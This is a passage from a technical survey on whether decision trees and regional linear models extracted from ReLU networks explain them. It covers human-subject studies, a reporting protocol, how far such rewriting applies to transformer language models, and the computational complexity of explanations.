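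Each extra line of rules added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each new intermediate concept added about six. Repeating a condition in several rules made little difference. The conference version, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), accordingly ranks new concepts as the kind of complexity that slows people most, followed by length and then repetition. People took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer on questions about a changed fact than on working out the answer, and they usually got more of them wrong.

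People were also 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled it out each time. This weakens one argument for extracting rules layer by layer, which is that hidden neurons might supply useful intermediate concepts. But each named concept in the experiment appeared in only two places, and participants had to use all of the concepts. A familiar concept that replaces a long condition in twenty rules might well save time.

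Complexity had almost no effect on accuracy. One reason may be that the practice questions had already screened out most people who found the task difficult, and the rest were told to put accuracy before speed. Busy users may make mistakes in cases where these participants took longer.

### Trees, linear formulas and a small ReLU network

The study closest to the subject of exact rewriting is by Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They asked 1,000 people to calculate a model's answer by hand, then to say what the answer would be after a small change to the input. Everyone saw a decision tree, a logistic regression and a ReLU network, trained on artificial data with two to five variables. For the logistic regression and the network, a worksheet led them through the arithmetic. Slack and colleagues describe the network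 as having three hidden neurons, although the worksheet they print has two layers of three. They analysed the answers of 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had tried:

| Model | Calculated answer correct | Answer after the change correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| ReLU network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

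Guessing would give 50% in the first two columns. For the changed input, people's answers about the network were not reliably better than guessing, even though their earlier calculations were still on the screen. Some people took more than half an hour on the network.

These results support rewriting a network as a small tree with one variable per test, but they are less encouraging for the trees that exact conversion produces, which use oblique tests. A path through an exact tree contains one oblique test for almost every hidden neuron, and each test takes about as much arithmetic as a logistic regression with the same variables. People in the study got logistic regressions wrong more than a third of the time. Lage and colleagues also cite a 2004 study by Hayete and Bienkowska in which people preferred trees without oblique tests.

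Following a network's arithmetic is also a narrow kind of understanding. The logistic regression was not significantly easier to calculate than the network, but it was easier to reason about when an input changed, because each weight shows directly how the output responds. A regional linear model has the same advantage as long as the changed input stays inside the region.

Studies of extracted models are smaller. Bastani and colleagues gave 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning a tree with 31 nodes, or a list or set of rules, and asked them, for example, what change would alter a prediction and which patients were at high risk. The students did at least as well with the trees as with the rules. In *RuleMatrix* (2018), people read an extracted list of 20 rules in an interactive grid and mostly answered correctly, but slowed down when they had to compare several rules.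 Neither result is much evidence of how a loan officer or a nurse would manage.

Layout may account for part of such differences. *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (2021) describes an experiment in which 338 people read rule sets in several layouts, some with each variable aligned in its own column. The experiment measured accuracy, response time, confidence and effort, and its designers expected alignment to affect mainly speed. A comparison between a tree and a set of rules may therefore measure only the difference in layout unless both are laid out well.

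### Whether a readable model improves decisions

People who can follow a model do not necessarily use it better. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some saw a model with two variables and others one with eight, and in each group some saw the weights and others only the prediction. The predictions were the same in every version, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

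People who saw the two-variable model with its weights were the best at guessing its predictions. But they did not follow their model's predictions more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-variable model. On ordinary apartments, everyone would have done better, on average, by accepting the prediction.

The more worrying result concerned a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it predicted far too high a price. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people who saw the weights from the odd combination of rooms. In the fourth experiment they added a note that the apartment was unusual, and the difference nearly disappeared.

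A regional linear model shown beside a prediction is a very similar display, so there is a good case for adding a warning when an input is unusual, such as when few training examples share its region. However, the participants were members of the public who had practised on only ten apartments, and finding a fault in a single prediction differs from auditing a whole model at leisure.

Training a network to be easier to explain can help people in some tasks. In *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019), participants needed an average of 8.00 steps to complete a task with explanations of a network trained this way, compared with 11.45 for a normally trained one. A few rounds took hundreds of steps, probably because people were clicking at random. Such rounds can raise an average substantially, so it would have been useful to report the median too.

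### Ratings by the designers

Sudjianto and Zhang assess comprehensibility without human participants. Using a template, they give a model up to four stars for properties such as sparsity, linearity and smoothness, then rate it overall for single predictions and for the model as a whole. They give both a sparse ReLU network and an ordinary decision tree 4 stars for single predictions and 2.5 for the whole model.

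Slack and colleagues' participants did not find trees and ReLU networks equally easy. The comparison isn't quite fair to Sudjianto and Zhang, because the participants worked through the network neuron by neuron and did not see its regional linear models. Still, a reader can follow an axis-aligned tree without multiplying anything, and the template does not rate how much work the reader must do. Sudjianto and Zhang also helped to develop the network methods they rate. The template is a reasonable checklist for designing a model, but its stars record the designers' expectations and should not replace a test on users.

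### A protocol for reporting an extracted tree

1. Name the network that the tree describes, and state whether anyone retrained or simplified it first. State whether the tree is exact for all inputs, exact only for the regions that the data reached, or a surrogate.
2. Describe the inputs used to measure fidelity, how many there were, and how any artificial ones were made.
3. Give the fidelity with a margin of error, next to the score of always predicting the network's most common class. For numerical outputs, give R².
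4. Repeat the measurement on close calls, chosen by the network's output and not by where the tree fails, and on at least one plausible set of shifted data.
5. Give the accuracy of the network, of the extracted tree, and of a tree of the same size grown directly from the true labels.
6. For rules, add the coverage, the share of inputs with conflicts, the default class and the way of settling conflicts.
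7. Report leaves, depth, average path length and variables per test, and print the whole tree. If it is too large to print, it is probably too large to read.
8. Extract the tree about ten times from new samples. Report which tests recur, and how often the tree and the network respond alike when one variable changes.
9. Before calling the tree understandable, give it to some of the people who are meant to use it, with the task they are meant to do, and report their mistakes and how long they took.

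## Applying the methods to transformer language models

The exact methods can rewrite only some parts of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector (a list of numbers). Each layer typically updates the vectors in two steps. Attention mixes in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward block, a small ordinary network, processes each token's vector separately. Normalisation keeps the vectors at a steady scale, and skip connections add each step's result to the vector it started from.

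### Which parts are piecewise linear

A feed-forward block with ReLU is a network with one hidden layer, so it can be rewritten exactly as a decision tree or as a set of linear models, one per region. The block takes a vector rather than text as input, so each test in the tree compares a weighted sum of several hundred unnamed numbers with a threshold.

Attention gives each token a score for every token it can draw on, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 (with softmax), and takes the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. The scores and the values both depend on the input. Suppose a token chooses between two positions with scores 0 and x, whose values are also 0 and x. The output is then

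x · e^x / (1 + e^x),

which is a smooth curve with no straight pieces. If attention simply took the value with the highest score, the output would be ReLU(x). Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, count linear regions for this all-or-nothing version. With N tokens, H heads (attention units that work in parallel) and L layers, the largest possible number of regions grows like N^(H·L), as long as H is smaller than the length of the vectors. With 12 heads and 12 layers, the exponent is 144. The count does not apply to ordinary softmax attention, which only comes close to the all-or-nothing version where one score is clearly the highest.

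| Part | Form | Exact finite tree with linear leaves? |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block, ReLU | piecewise linear | yes |
| Feed-forward block, squared ReLU or ReLU gate | piecewise quadratic | no, but the tests are still oblique |
| Feed-forward block, GELU or SiLU | smooth | no |
| Softmax attention | smooth | no |
| Layer normalisation | divides by a quantity that varies with the input | no |
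| Skip connection | linear | yes, without any tests |

A standard transformer therefore has no finite exact tree, even if all its feed-forward blocks use ReLU.

The feed-forward block in many recent models is not piecewise linear either. It typically multiplies one weighted sum of the input by a gate, which is another weighted sum passed through a smooth function, usually SiLU or GELU (*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, 2025). SiLU, also called Swish, is the curve in the attention example. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) puts ReLU back into the gate, so many of the products are exactly zero. Where the gate is positive, the block still multiplies two linear functions of the input, so its output is quadratic.

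ReLU has also returned in squared form. A neuron with z = 3 outputs 9, and one with z = −3 outputs 0. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists Nvidia's Nemotron family and the small Modded-NanoGPT among the models that use it. Within one block, the on/off boundaries are still flat, so an oblique tree can sort every input into its region, but its leaves must contain quadratic rather than linear formulas.

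### The size of one block

OPT-125M, a small language model that Meta released in 2022, uses plain ReLU. Each of its 12 feed-forward blocks receives a vector of 768 numbers and has 3,072 hidden neurons, so one block has 2^3072 conceivable activation patterns, a number with 925 digits. By the formula for a single hidden layer with 768 inputs, at most about 2^2487 of these patterns can occur, which is still a number with 749 digits.

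Following a single path through the tree is feasible but not very informative. With one hidden layer, the tests use the neurons' weights and biases, so the path contains about 2.4 million numbers copied from the block. The linear model at the end of the path has another 590,000, compared with only 4.7 million in the whole block.

The number of patterns that occur in practice is much smaller, but published counts for ordinary text are hard to find. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, counted them in a two-layer ReLU transformer trained on strings of brackets, with 256 hidden neurons in each block. In 220,738 samples, the first block had 67,313 different patterns and the second had 145,834, so each pattern in the second block occurred in only about 1.5 samples on average. For that block, a tree built only from the patterns in the data, as RENTT builds it, would be little more than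 a list of samples. Ordinary text is far more varied than brackets, and OPT-125M's blocks have twelve times as many neurons, so their patterns would probably repeat even less often.

Few feed-forward neurons are active at once. Zhu and colleagues found that 92.7% of the feed-forward activations in Nemotron-H-8B were zero. In Modded-NanoGPT, the share of zeros rose from about 50% at the start of training to 82%, although nothing in the training rewarded zeros. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026) reports that more than 90% of activations were zero with squared ReLU.

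This shortens each regional formula, since neurons that are off drop out of it, but it does not make the tree small. If exactly 223 of 3,072 neurons were on, about Nemotron's share, there would still be roughly 10^346 ways to choose them. Different tokens also switch on different neurons. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) studied a six-layer model with 32,768 hidden neurons per block and found that the number of neurons a layer uses over a whole batch of text cannot simply be inferred from the number it uses for one token.

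### A linear map for one input

Although the whole model is not piecewise linear, one can still write its output for a particular text as matrices times the input vectors. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, does this by running the model once and then treating some of the values it calculated as constants:

1. In each normalisation, keep the divisor fixed.
2. In each feed-forward block, keep the gate's output fixed and let the other factor vary. For an activation such as SiLU without a separate gate, keep its sigmoid factor fixed.
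3. In each attention head, keep the attention weights fixed and let the value vectors vary.

With some values held fixed, only weighted sums remain, and multiplying them out gives one matrix per input token. If the model has no bias terms, multiplying each matrix by its token's vector and adding the results gives the model's output vector. The software computes the matrices as a gradient, treating the fixed values as constants.

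Golden applied the method to Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2. The largest model was a compressed Llama with 70 billion parameters. The relative error was about 10^−6 in single precision and 10^−3 in half precision. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, a later version of the paper, reports a relative error below 10^−13 in double precision for models of up to 14 billion parameters. Calculating the matrices for eight tokens took about 10 seconds on Llama 3.2 3B. Each matrix has 3,072 rows and columns, so the eight matrices that explain a single prediction contain about 75 million numbers.

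Golden summarises a matrix using the singular value decomposition, which splits it into pairs of input and output directions, ranked by how strongly the matrix connects them. Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most" as the next word after "The bridge out of Marin is the". The words closest to the strongest output directions include "most" and "first", and those closest to the input directions include "bridge" and "Marin". In Qwen 3 14B, directions related to bridges and highways become readable by about layer 25, while those from early layers are unintelligible.

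Golden also finds that a few directions dominate. Golden measures this with the *stable rank*, which is the sum of the squared singular values (the strengths of the pairs) divided by the largest square. For the first token of 100 short phrases, it averaged 1.01 in Qwen 3 and 1.06 in Llama 3. The stable rank alone does not support Golden's conclusion that a few directions can approximate the whole calculation. With a stable rank of 1.01, a second direction could be a tenth as strong as the first, and it could contribute more to the output if the token's vector points mostly along it.

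### Why the map is not a regional linear model

A regional linear model holds throughout its region, and its weights equal the gradient. Golden's map generally has neither property, because it keeps values fixed that would normally change whenever the input changes.

For example, a SiLU neuron with input x = 2 has a sigmoid factor of 0.881 and outputs 1.76. Fixing the factor gives the map 0.881x, which is exact at x = 2 but gives 2.64 at x = 3, where the neuron outputs 2.86. The neuron's slope at x = 2 is 1.09 rather than 0.881, because increasing x also increases the sigmoid factor. The tangent line at x = 2, 1.09x − 0.42, gives 2.85 at x = 3. The gradient therefore predicts the effect of this change much better than the fixed map does.

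Golden reports that the ordinary gradient fails to reproduce the model's output. This is true of the gradient times the input, which here gives 2.18, but that product leaves out the constant −0.42. For any smooth function, the gradient times the input plus the right constant equals the output exactly at the input where the gradient is calculated.

The fixed linear map is not unique. If a gated neuron multiplies 2 by 3, holding the 2 constant credits the output to the 3, and holding the 3 constant credits it to the 2. Both maps give 6. The input and output alone are enough to build a matrix that reproduces the output, since y·xᵀ/|x|² maps any nonzero input vector x to any output vector y. A tiny reconstruction error therefore confirms that the software's arithmetic is correct, but not that the matrix explains the model.

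The later version therefore calls the models "pointwise" linear and states that they are not piecewise linear. Golden argues that nearby inputs matter less here because real text uses only a fixed set of token vectors. But people often want to know how the output would change if one word were different, and changing a word generally changes all the matrices.

Using a matrix on a different text is a more demanding test. Golden calculated a matrix from the phrase "The Golden Gate" and mixed its output into a middle layer while the model continued another phrase. Qwen 3 8B then completed "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge, and Llama 3.1 8B generated text about a nonexistent trail of that name in the Grand Canyon. These are two of only three pilot examples, but they suggest the matrices contain some reusable information.

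Arcadia Science (2025) traces the method back to ReLU networks without biases, where every regional constant is zero, so the ordinary gradient times the input gives the output. The article also mentions companion work that applies such maps to models of gene expression and of how genes affect traits.

The Jacobian lens, a related tool, uses ordinary gradients. It averages the gradient matrices from a middle layer to the last layer over many prompts, then translates the result into words (*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, 2026). The average describes a general tendency rather than a particular prediction, and *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) warns that its main directions can differ greatly from those of the individual matrices.

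### Programs and rules for single components

Surrogates can also approximate components that are not piecewise linear. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write short Python programs that predict an attention head's weights from the text alone. They scored each program by how much its predicted weights overlapped with the real ones, dividing the sum of the smaller weights at each position by the sum of the larger weights.

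Choosing the best program for each head from the whole collection gave an average overlap of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. If a program's weights for each token add up to 1, as the head's do, an overlap of 79% means that the program puts only about 12% of the attention on the wrong tokens. The best program was usually one written for a different head, and many GPT-2 heads attend mainly to the first token.

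Hayes and colleagues also replaced heads in the models with the programs, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, by 16% in the best case. Programs of the wrong kind raised it by more than 1,000% after only 5–10% of the heads had been replaced. In TinyLlama, however, deleting the heads did no more harm than replacing them with the right programs until about a quarter were gone, so some of the heads that are easiest to describe contribute very little. The programs also predict only which tokens a head attends to, so the model's own weights must still compute the information it passes on.

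Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, extract rules that describe the outputs of GPT-2's attention heads. They split each head's output into features, which are directions that are active only in certain contexts, and then look for pairs of earlier features that activate them. One feature in the first layer responds to "then" after "If". Another responds to the "com" in a web address, but less strongly if "twitter" appears in the text. This exception is easy to miss when looking only at texts where the feature is active.

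About 100 if-then rules describe most features well, though the fit is worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy because it compared each feature's 100 strongest activations with 100 cases where the feature was completely inactive, leaving out weak activations. The rules translate directly into words only in the first layer. In later layers, they refer to other features, which need explanations of their own.

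In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) asks when a feed-forward block does something that a single linear formula could not. GPT-2 small has 3,072 GELU neurons per block, and Balogh counts a neuron as on if its output exceeds 0.1. On/off states predicted which tokens need nonlinear processing with 79.2% accuracy, and the exact activations did no better, at 78.8%. The exact activations better predicted the size of the nonlinear part, with an R² of 0.36 compared with 0.22 for the on/off states.

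In the last block, a short rule describes much of this pattern. When seven particular neurons are all on, an eighth is on for only 0.5% of tokens, and removing the block raises perplexity by 10%. When all seven are off, the eighth is on for 94.7% of tokens, and removing the block raises perplexity by 43%. None of 1,000 random choices of similar neurons showed as strong a relationship. The rule predicts when the block matters but not what it outputs.

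## Judging whether an exact rewriting explains a network

A plain ReLU network, unlike a transformer, always has an exact rewriting as a decision tree or as region-wise linear models. People disagree about whether such a rewriting explains the network, partly because they want explanations for different purposes. Lipton (2016) complains in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that many papers call a model interpretable without defining the term.

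### The argument from exactness

Aytekin drew the boldest conclusion, writing in the first abstract that the equivalence with trees makes the "black-box" understanding of networks obsolete. The argument is that every decision becomes a path of exact yes/no tests that anyone can check by arithmetic. Chu et al. and Sudjianto et al. rely more on the formula at the end of the path, which gives the exact weight of each variable and is the same for all inputs in a region.

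Monke and colleagues defend using the tree to derive explanations, rather than reading the tree itself. They want explanations to be correct, meaning that they agree with the model, and consistent, meaning that a method gives the same result for any two models that compute the same function. Weights calculated from the network itself are correct by construction, but as the dispute over "ground truth" showed, this does not settle which baseline to measure contributions from. They take both properties from a published list of twelve and note that some of these conflict, such as completeness and compactness. An exact tree is as complete as possible but usually far from compact.

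*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives another argument for exactness. If a tenth of a surrogate's explanations are wrong, people cannot know whether to trust any particular one. An exact rewriting avoids this problem. But the paper also claims that a completely faithful explanation would make the original model unnecessary, and that the original model would then count as interpretable. A tree with a million leaves is a counterexample, because it can be completely faithful and a person may still learn very little from it.

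### Copied structure and mixed tests

Every number in an exact tree is computed from the network's weights, so the tree contains the same information but takes up more space. Lipton argues that decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and suggests that a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact network.

Copies of the same logic take up much of the extra space. *CDT* (2020), a paper on decision trees for control, gives the example of a hand-written program that lands a simulated spacecraft. The program calculates two intermediate quantities and then uses them to choose an action. An ordinary tree has nowhere to store these quantities, so when the program is rewritten as one, several branches repeat the part that chooses the action. The paper therefore lets trees calculate intermediate quantities too.

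A single hidden neuron can produce several different tests in the tree. Someone who saw only the example network's full tree would have to work out that the tests on 1 − 2x2 and x1 − x2 − 1 come from the same neuron.

Another objection is that the tests combine input variables. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) describes such tests, called oblique, as more flexible but less interpretable than tests on one variable. *CDT* takes the opposite view because a tree with oblique tests can be smaller and have fewer parameters. Both views can be right, depending on how many variables each test contains.

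In *Explaining Multivariate Decision Trees*, Carbonnel, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of tree on 47 data sets: ordinary trees of depth 7, and trees of depth 5 whose tests could combine two variables, such as "fewer than three seats or low safety". The trees with combined tests averaged about 17 nodes and the ordinary trees 52, with similar accuracy (86.1% and 85.2%). Explaining a decision took about three variables with either kind, as they intended when choosing the depths. These results give some support for tests that combine two variables, but not for the tests in a converted image network, which can combine 784.

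Even a short formula may mean little when its inputs are pixels. Lipton calls a model *decomposable* if each of its inputs, weights and calculations has an intuitive explanation, such as "diastolic blood pressure over 150". A single pixel has no such explanation, because moving the picture slightly changes what the pixel shows. Weights on meaningful variables can also mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight on vaccination may suggest that it raises or lowers the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes variables such as old age. The weight describes the model correctly either way, but it doesn't establish the vaccine's effect.

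### Three questions about a decision

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares the interpretability of models in a way that doesn't depend on taste. One kind of model counts as more interpretable than another if it takes less computation to answer a chosen set of questions that people ask about a model's decisions. All the inputs are yes/no variables.

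We can illustrate the questions with a small classifier from Carbonnel and colleagues, giving its variables names from lending. It approves applicants who have no debts. It also approves those who have a job and either are existing customers or have a guarantor. For example, it approves a new customer who has debts, a job and a guarantor.

- *Smallest change*: how few variables must change to reverse the decision? Here one is enough, because losing either the job or the guarantor leads to a refusal.
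- *Smallest sufficient reason*: what is the smallest set of the applicant's values that guarantees the decision, whatever the other values are? Here it is the job and the guarantor.
- *Counting completions*: if we know only some of the values, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval? If we know only that an applicant has debts, the answer is 3 out of 8.

Written as a tree, this classifier tests debts, job, new customer and guarantor, in that order. A program can find the fewest changes to the applicant's answers that would lead to refusal by working up from the leaves. It gives each "refuse" leaf the value 0 and each "approve" leaf the value infinity. At every test it compares the value below the applicant's own answer with 1 plus the value below the other answer, and keeps the smaller. The value at the root is the number of changes needed, which is 1 here.

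Counting works similarly, but it averages the approval shares of each test's two branches. Half of the inputs that reach the guarantor test lead to approval. The share is (1/2 + 1)/2 = 3/4 at the customer test and (3/4 + 0)/2 = 3/8 at the job test, which only applicants with debts reach.

A linear model compares one weighted sum with a threshold. The smallest change flips the variables that contribute most to the current decision, and the smallest sufficient reason also consists of the variables that contribute most. Counting is hard even for a linear model, because it includes the problem of counting the ways to pack a knapsack without exceeding its weight limit.

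Barceló and colleagues prove the following results. Their decision diagrams are trees whose branches may rejoin and which never test a variable twice on the same path:

| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a proposed sufficient reason | polynomial | polynomial | co-NP-complete |
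| Counting completions | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. All known methods for the other entries take exponential time in the worst case. Researchers believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. #P is the class of counting problems that corresponds to NP.

Every question is therefore easier to answer for decision diagrams than for networks, and every question except exact counting is easier for linear models than for networks. An efficient method can approximate the count for linear models but, under standard assumptions, not for networks. Finding the smallest change is also harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, if a further unproven assumption holds and the weights have few digits.

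Barceló and colleagues say that their notion of interpretability is not the definitive one. It concerns worst cases, and whether it ranks trees or linear models as more interpretable depends on the question asked. It measures how easily a computer can find an explanation, not how easily a person can follow the model. A linear model with 10,000 inputs does well on three of the four questions, though nobody could take in all its weights.

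### Why conversion does not make the questions easy

Converting a network into a tree and then using the table's fast methods for trees cannot be fast in general. If a program could convert every network with yes/no inputs into a decision diagram in polynomial time, it could also find smallest changes for networks in polynomial time, and all other NP-complete problems would be solvable in polynomial time too. Few researchers believe this is possible, and if it is not, the conversion must be slow for some networks.

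The fast methods are fast only relative to the size of the tree, which can be exponentially larger than the network. Thirty yes/no variables give about a billion possible inputs. If the tree has hundreds of millions of leaves, going through it takes about as long as running the network on every input, which doesn't require a tree. This search has to start over for each new applicant, because finding the smallest change means going through the whole tree.

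The size also depends on the kind of tree. Consider a classifier that outputs "yes" if an odd number of its 30 variables are true. A ReLU network needs one hidden layer of 30 neurons. An ordinary tree has to test every variable on every path, so it has 2^30 leaves, about a billion. A diagram whose branches rejoin needs only 59 tests, because it only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even. An oblique tree can test the count directly ("are more than 15 true?"), so it needs only 31 leaves and at most five tests per path.

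### From single variables to weighted sums

An oblique tree can thus be far smaller than the diagrams that Barceló and colleagues studied, but their fast methods do not work on it. Those methods rely on each test using a single variable that no other test on the path uses, whereas an oblique tree can use the same variable in every test.

Even a tree with two oblique tests can be hard to analyse. Suppose each yes/no variable determines whether a given amount, such as 3, 5 or 9, is added to a total. The tree tests whether the total is at least 11 and whether it is more than 11, and outputs "yes" only if it is exactly 11. No selection of 3, 5 and 9 adds up to 11, so the tree always outputs "no" for these amounts. For a long list of large amounts, deciding whether any selection gives the required total is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. Checking a sufficient reason for such a three-leaf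 tree is therefore hard too.

The difficulty disappears if the variables can take any value. Between 0 and 1, for instance, a third of the 9 together with the 3 and the 5 makes 11, and linear programming finds such solutions quickly. Carbonnel and colleagues use this to show that for oblique trees with real-valued inputs, a program can find a sufficient reason in polynomial time:

1. Start with all the input's values fixed.
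2. Release one variable. For every leaf with a different class, use linear programming to check whether any input with the remaining fixed values can reach it.
3. If none can, leave the variable free. Otherwise fix it again.
4. Repeat for the other variables.

The example network classifies the input (0, 1) as "no". With x2 fixed at 1, no value of x1 gives "yes", because "yes" requires x2 < 0.25. If x2 could vary too, "yes" would be possible, so the sufficient reason is x2 = 1. A tree that starts with the test x1 − x2 > 1.5 sends this input to a "no" leaf after that one test, which contains both variables. The path is correct, but it doesn't show that x1 is irrelevant to this decision.

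Carbonnel and colleagues stress that the result depends on all the variables being real-valued. A lender's data usually combine amounts, such as income, with yes/no facts, such as whether the applicant has a guarantor, so the guarantee often does not apply. Even when it does, the running time depends on the number of leaves, which can be enormous for a converted network.

### Predicting the network by hand

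Lipton calls a model *simulatable* if a person can take an input and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. He distinguishes the model's total size from the work needed for one prediction, because a tree can be very large while each of its paths is short.

An exact tree is usually larger than its network. Whether it makes a single prediction easier to work through depends on the number of inputs. Consider a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons and one output. With two inputs, the network needs 1,120 multiplications for a prediction, while a path through its exact tree needs at most 130. With 784 inputs, as for a small image, the network needs 26,144 multiplications and the path needs up to 50,960, about twice as many.

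Even 130 multiplications are too many for most purposes, because people in the experiments described earlier often made mistakes with a single linear formula. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) makes ordinary trees simulatable by limiting their depth, but an exact conversion can't do this because the network determines the depth. Except for very small networks, such as the one-neuron car controller, the exact form doesn't help here, and a small surrogate is the better choice.

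### Explaining one decision

The exact form is more helpful for explaining a single decision, although the path is seldom the best explanation. *On Explaining Decision Trees* proves that a path can be arbitrarily longer than a minimal sufficient reason, even in an ordinary tree. In the lending example, the path has four tests, but the job and the guarantor are enough to determine the decision.

Releasing one variable at a time finds a reason with nothing superfluous in it, but a shorter one may exist. Finding the shortest is NP-complete even for ordinary trees. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that the problem gets harder if the values only have to make the decision probable, for example for 90% of the ways of filling in the other variables. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can then find even a set with nothing superfluous, except for some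 kinds of tree, such as those in which raising a variable can never turn a "yes" into a "no". One reason for the difficulty is that fixing more variables can make the decision less probable. In the lending example, 11 of the 16 possible applicants get approval, but only 3 of the 8 with debts do.

*Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (Kozachinskiy, 2023) proves that approximating the size of the smallest such set is also hard. For example, take a tree over 10,000 variables, and suppose we know that either ten values are enough to make the decision at least 75% probable, or no set of fewer than 9,990 values makes it even 25% probable. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can tell in general which of the two holds. This is a worst-case result, and practical trees may be much easier.

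Telling an applicant what to change is a more manageable problem. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees*, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2021) find the smallest change exactly. They find the point closest to the applicant's original input in each leaf that has the desired class, then choose the closest of these points. The search within one leaf is a linear or quadratic programme, which solvers handle quickly.

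For the example network, one of the exact class trees has two "yes" leaves. The input (1, 0.5) has class "no". The nearest point of one "yes" leaf is (1.5, 0), at a distance of 0.71, and the nearest point of the other is (1.75, 0.25), at 0.79. The smallest change that gives "yes" is therefore to move just past (1.5, 0), raising x1 by about 0.5 and lowering x2 by about 0.5. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada remark that this kind of explanation doesn't require an interpretable model if its purpose is to help someone act rather than understand.

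The method is practical for oblique trees trained in the usual way because these have few leaves, but a converted network may have millions. Searching only the regions that contain training data can miss the best answer. If no training example had fallen in the region of (1.5, 0), such a search would have returned the longer move to (1.75, 0.25). The regional linear model still takes little computation for a large network, but it is reliable only up to the region's boundary, where the weights may change suddenly.

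### Verifying a small controller

Chang and colleagues propose keeping the network as the controller and using the tree only for the proofs. The tree must be exact because their controllers choose between a few fixed actions, such as pushing left or right, so a tiny error in the outputs can change which action is chosen. They point out that such controllers tend to amplify the approximation errors of the usual verification methods.

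The running times described earlier support using the exact form to verify small controllers with very few inputs. Most claims about understanding have less evidence than this.

### Finding faults

Exactness also helps in audits. A surrogate with perfect fidelity can still use the wrong one of two correlated variables, and *How do I fool you?* (2019) warns that it can therefore hide a model's faults. For example, if a lender's network penalises certain postcodes, a surrogate might use only income, while the regional linear models would show the weight on postcode.

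The weights are available without building the tree, and someone still has to recognise that one of them is a fault. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. A reader could see the negative weight on asthma in a regional linear model, but would need medical knowledge to recognise that using the model to decide who gets treatment would be dangerous.

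When a network has thousands of regions, a person cannot check every weight, but a program can search for regions where a forbidden variable has a large weight. So far, the evidence that exact rewritings explain networks consists mainly of worked examples, such as the misclassified images of clothes that Chu and colleagues traced to bright pixels. A trial comparing how well auditors find planted faults with and without the exact rewriting would be more convincing.

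### Learning the network's algorithm

Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares understanding a network to reverse engineering a compiled program from only its machine instructions. The goal is to recover the variables and steps of the original algorithm. An exact tree does almost the opposite, since it lists what happens in each case separately.

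Research on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock (9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock), shows the difference between describing a network exactly and explaining it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) recounts how Nanda and colleagues worked out most of the algorithm in a small transformer but left its ReLU layer unexplained. Zhong and colleagues later described such a layer by running it on every possible input. The 2024 paper objects that this description restates the function it is meant to explain, so it compresses nothing, and that listing every input becomes impossible for larger problems. The paper instead treats the layer as a form of numerical integration, which approximates an area by adding up slices.

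An exact tree is shorter than a list of all inputs because each leaf covers a whole region. But the same objection applies if the tree has many leaves, as it does for the repeated tent map.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) explores whether regions could still help explain a network. It compares single regions to atoms and groups of regions to molecules. It predicts that boundaries between regions reflect boundaries between meanings. It also predicts that when a direction in the network's internal values stands for several unrelated concepts, different groups of regions will separate them. This approach uses regions as data for finding larger patterns, so a list of regions alone is not yet an explanation.

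### Do only the regions with data matter?

Defenders of exact rewriting can reply that most of these objections concern regions that no real input reaches. Chu and colleagues add that some inputs must share an activation pattern, because a network has finitely many patterns but can receive any number of inputs. This guarantees little in practice, because although 8,000 images must share at most 1,024 patterns in a network with 10 hidden neurons, a network with 64 has more conceivable patterns than any data set has examples.

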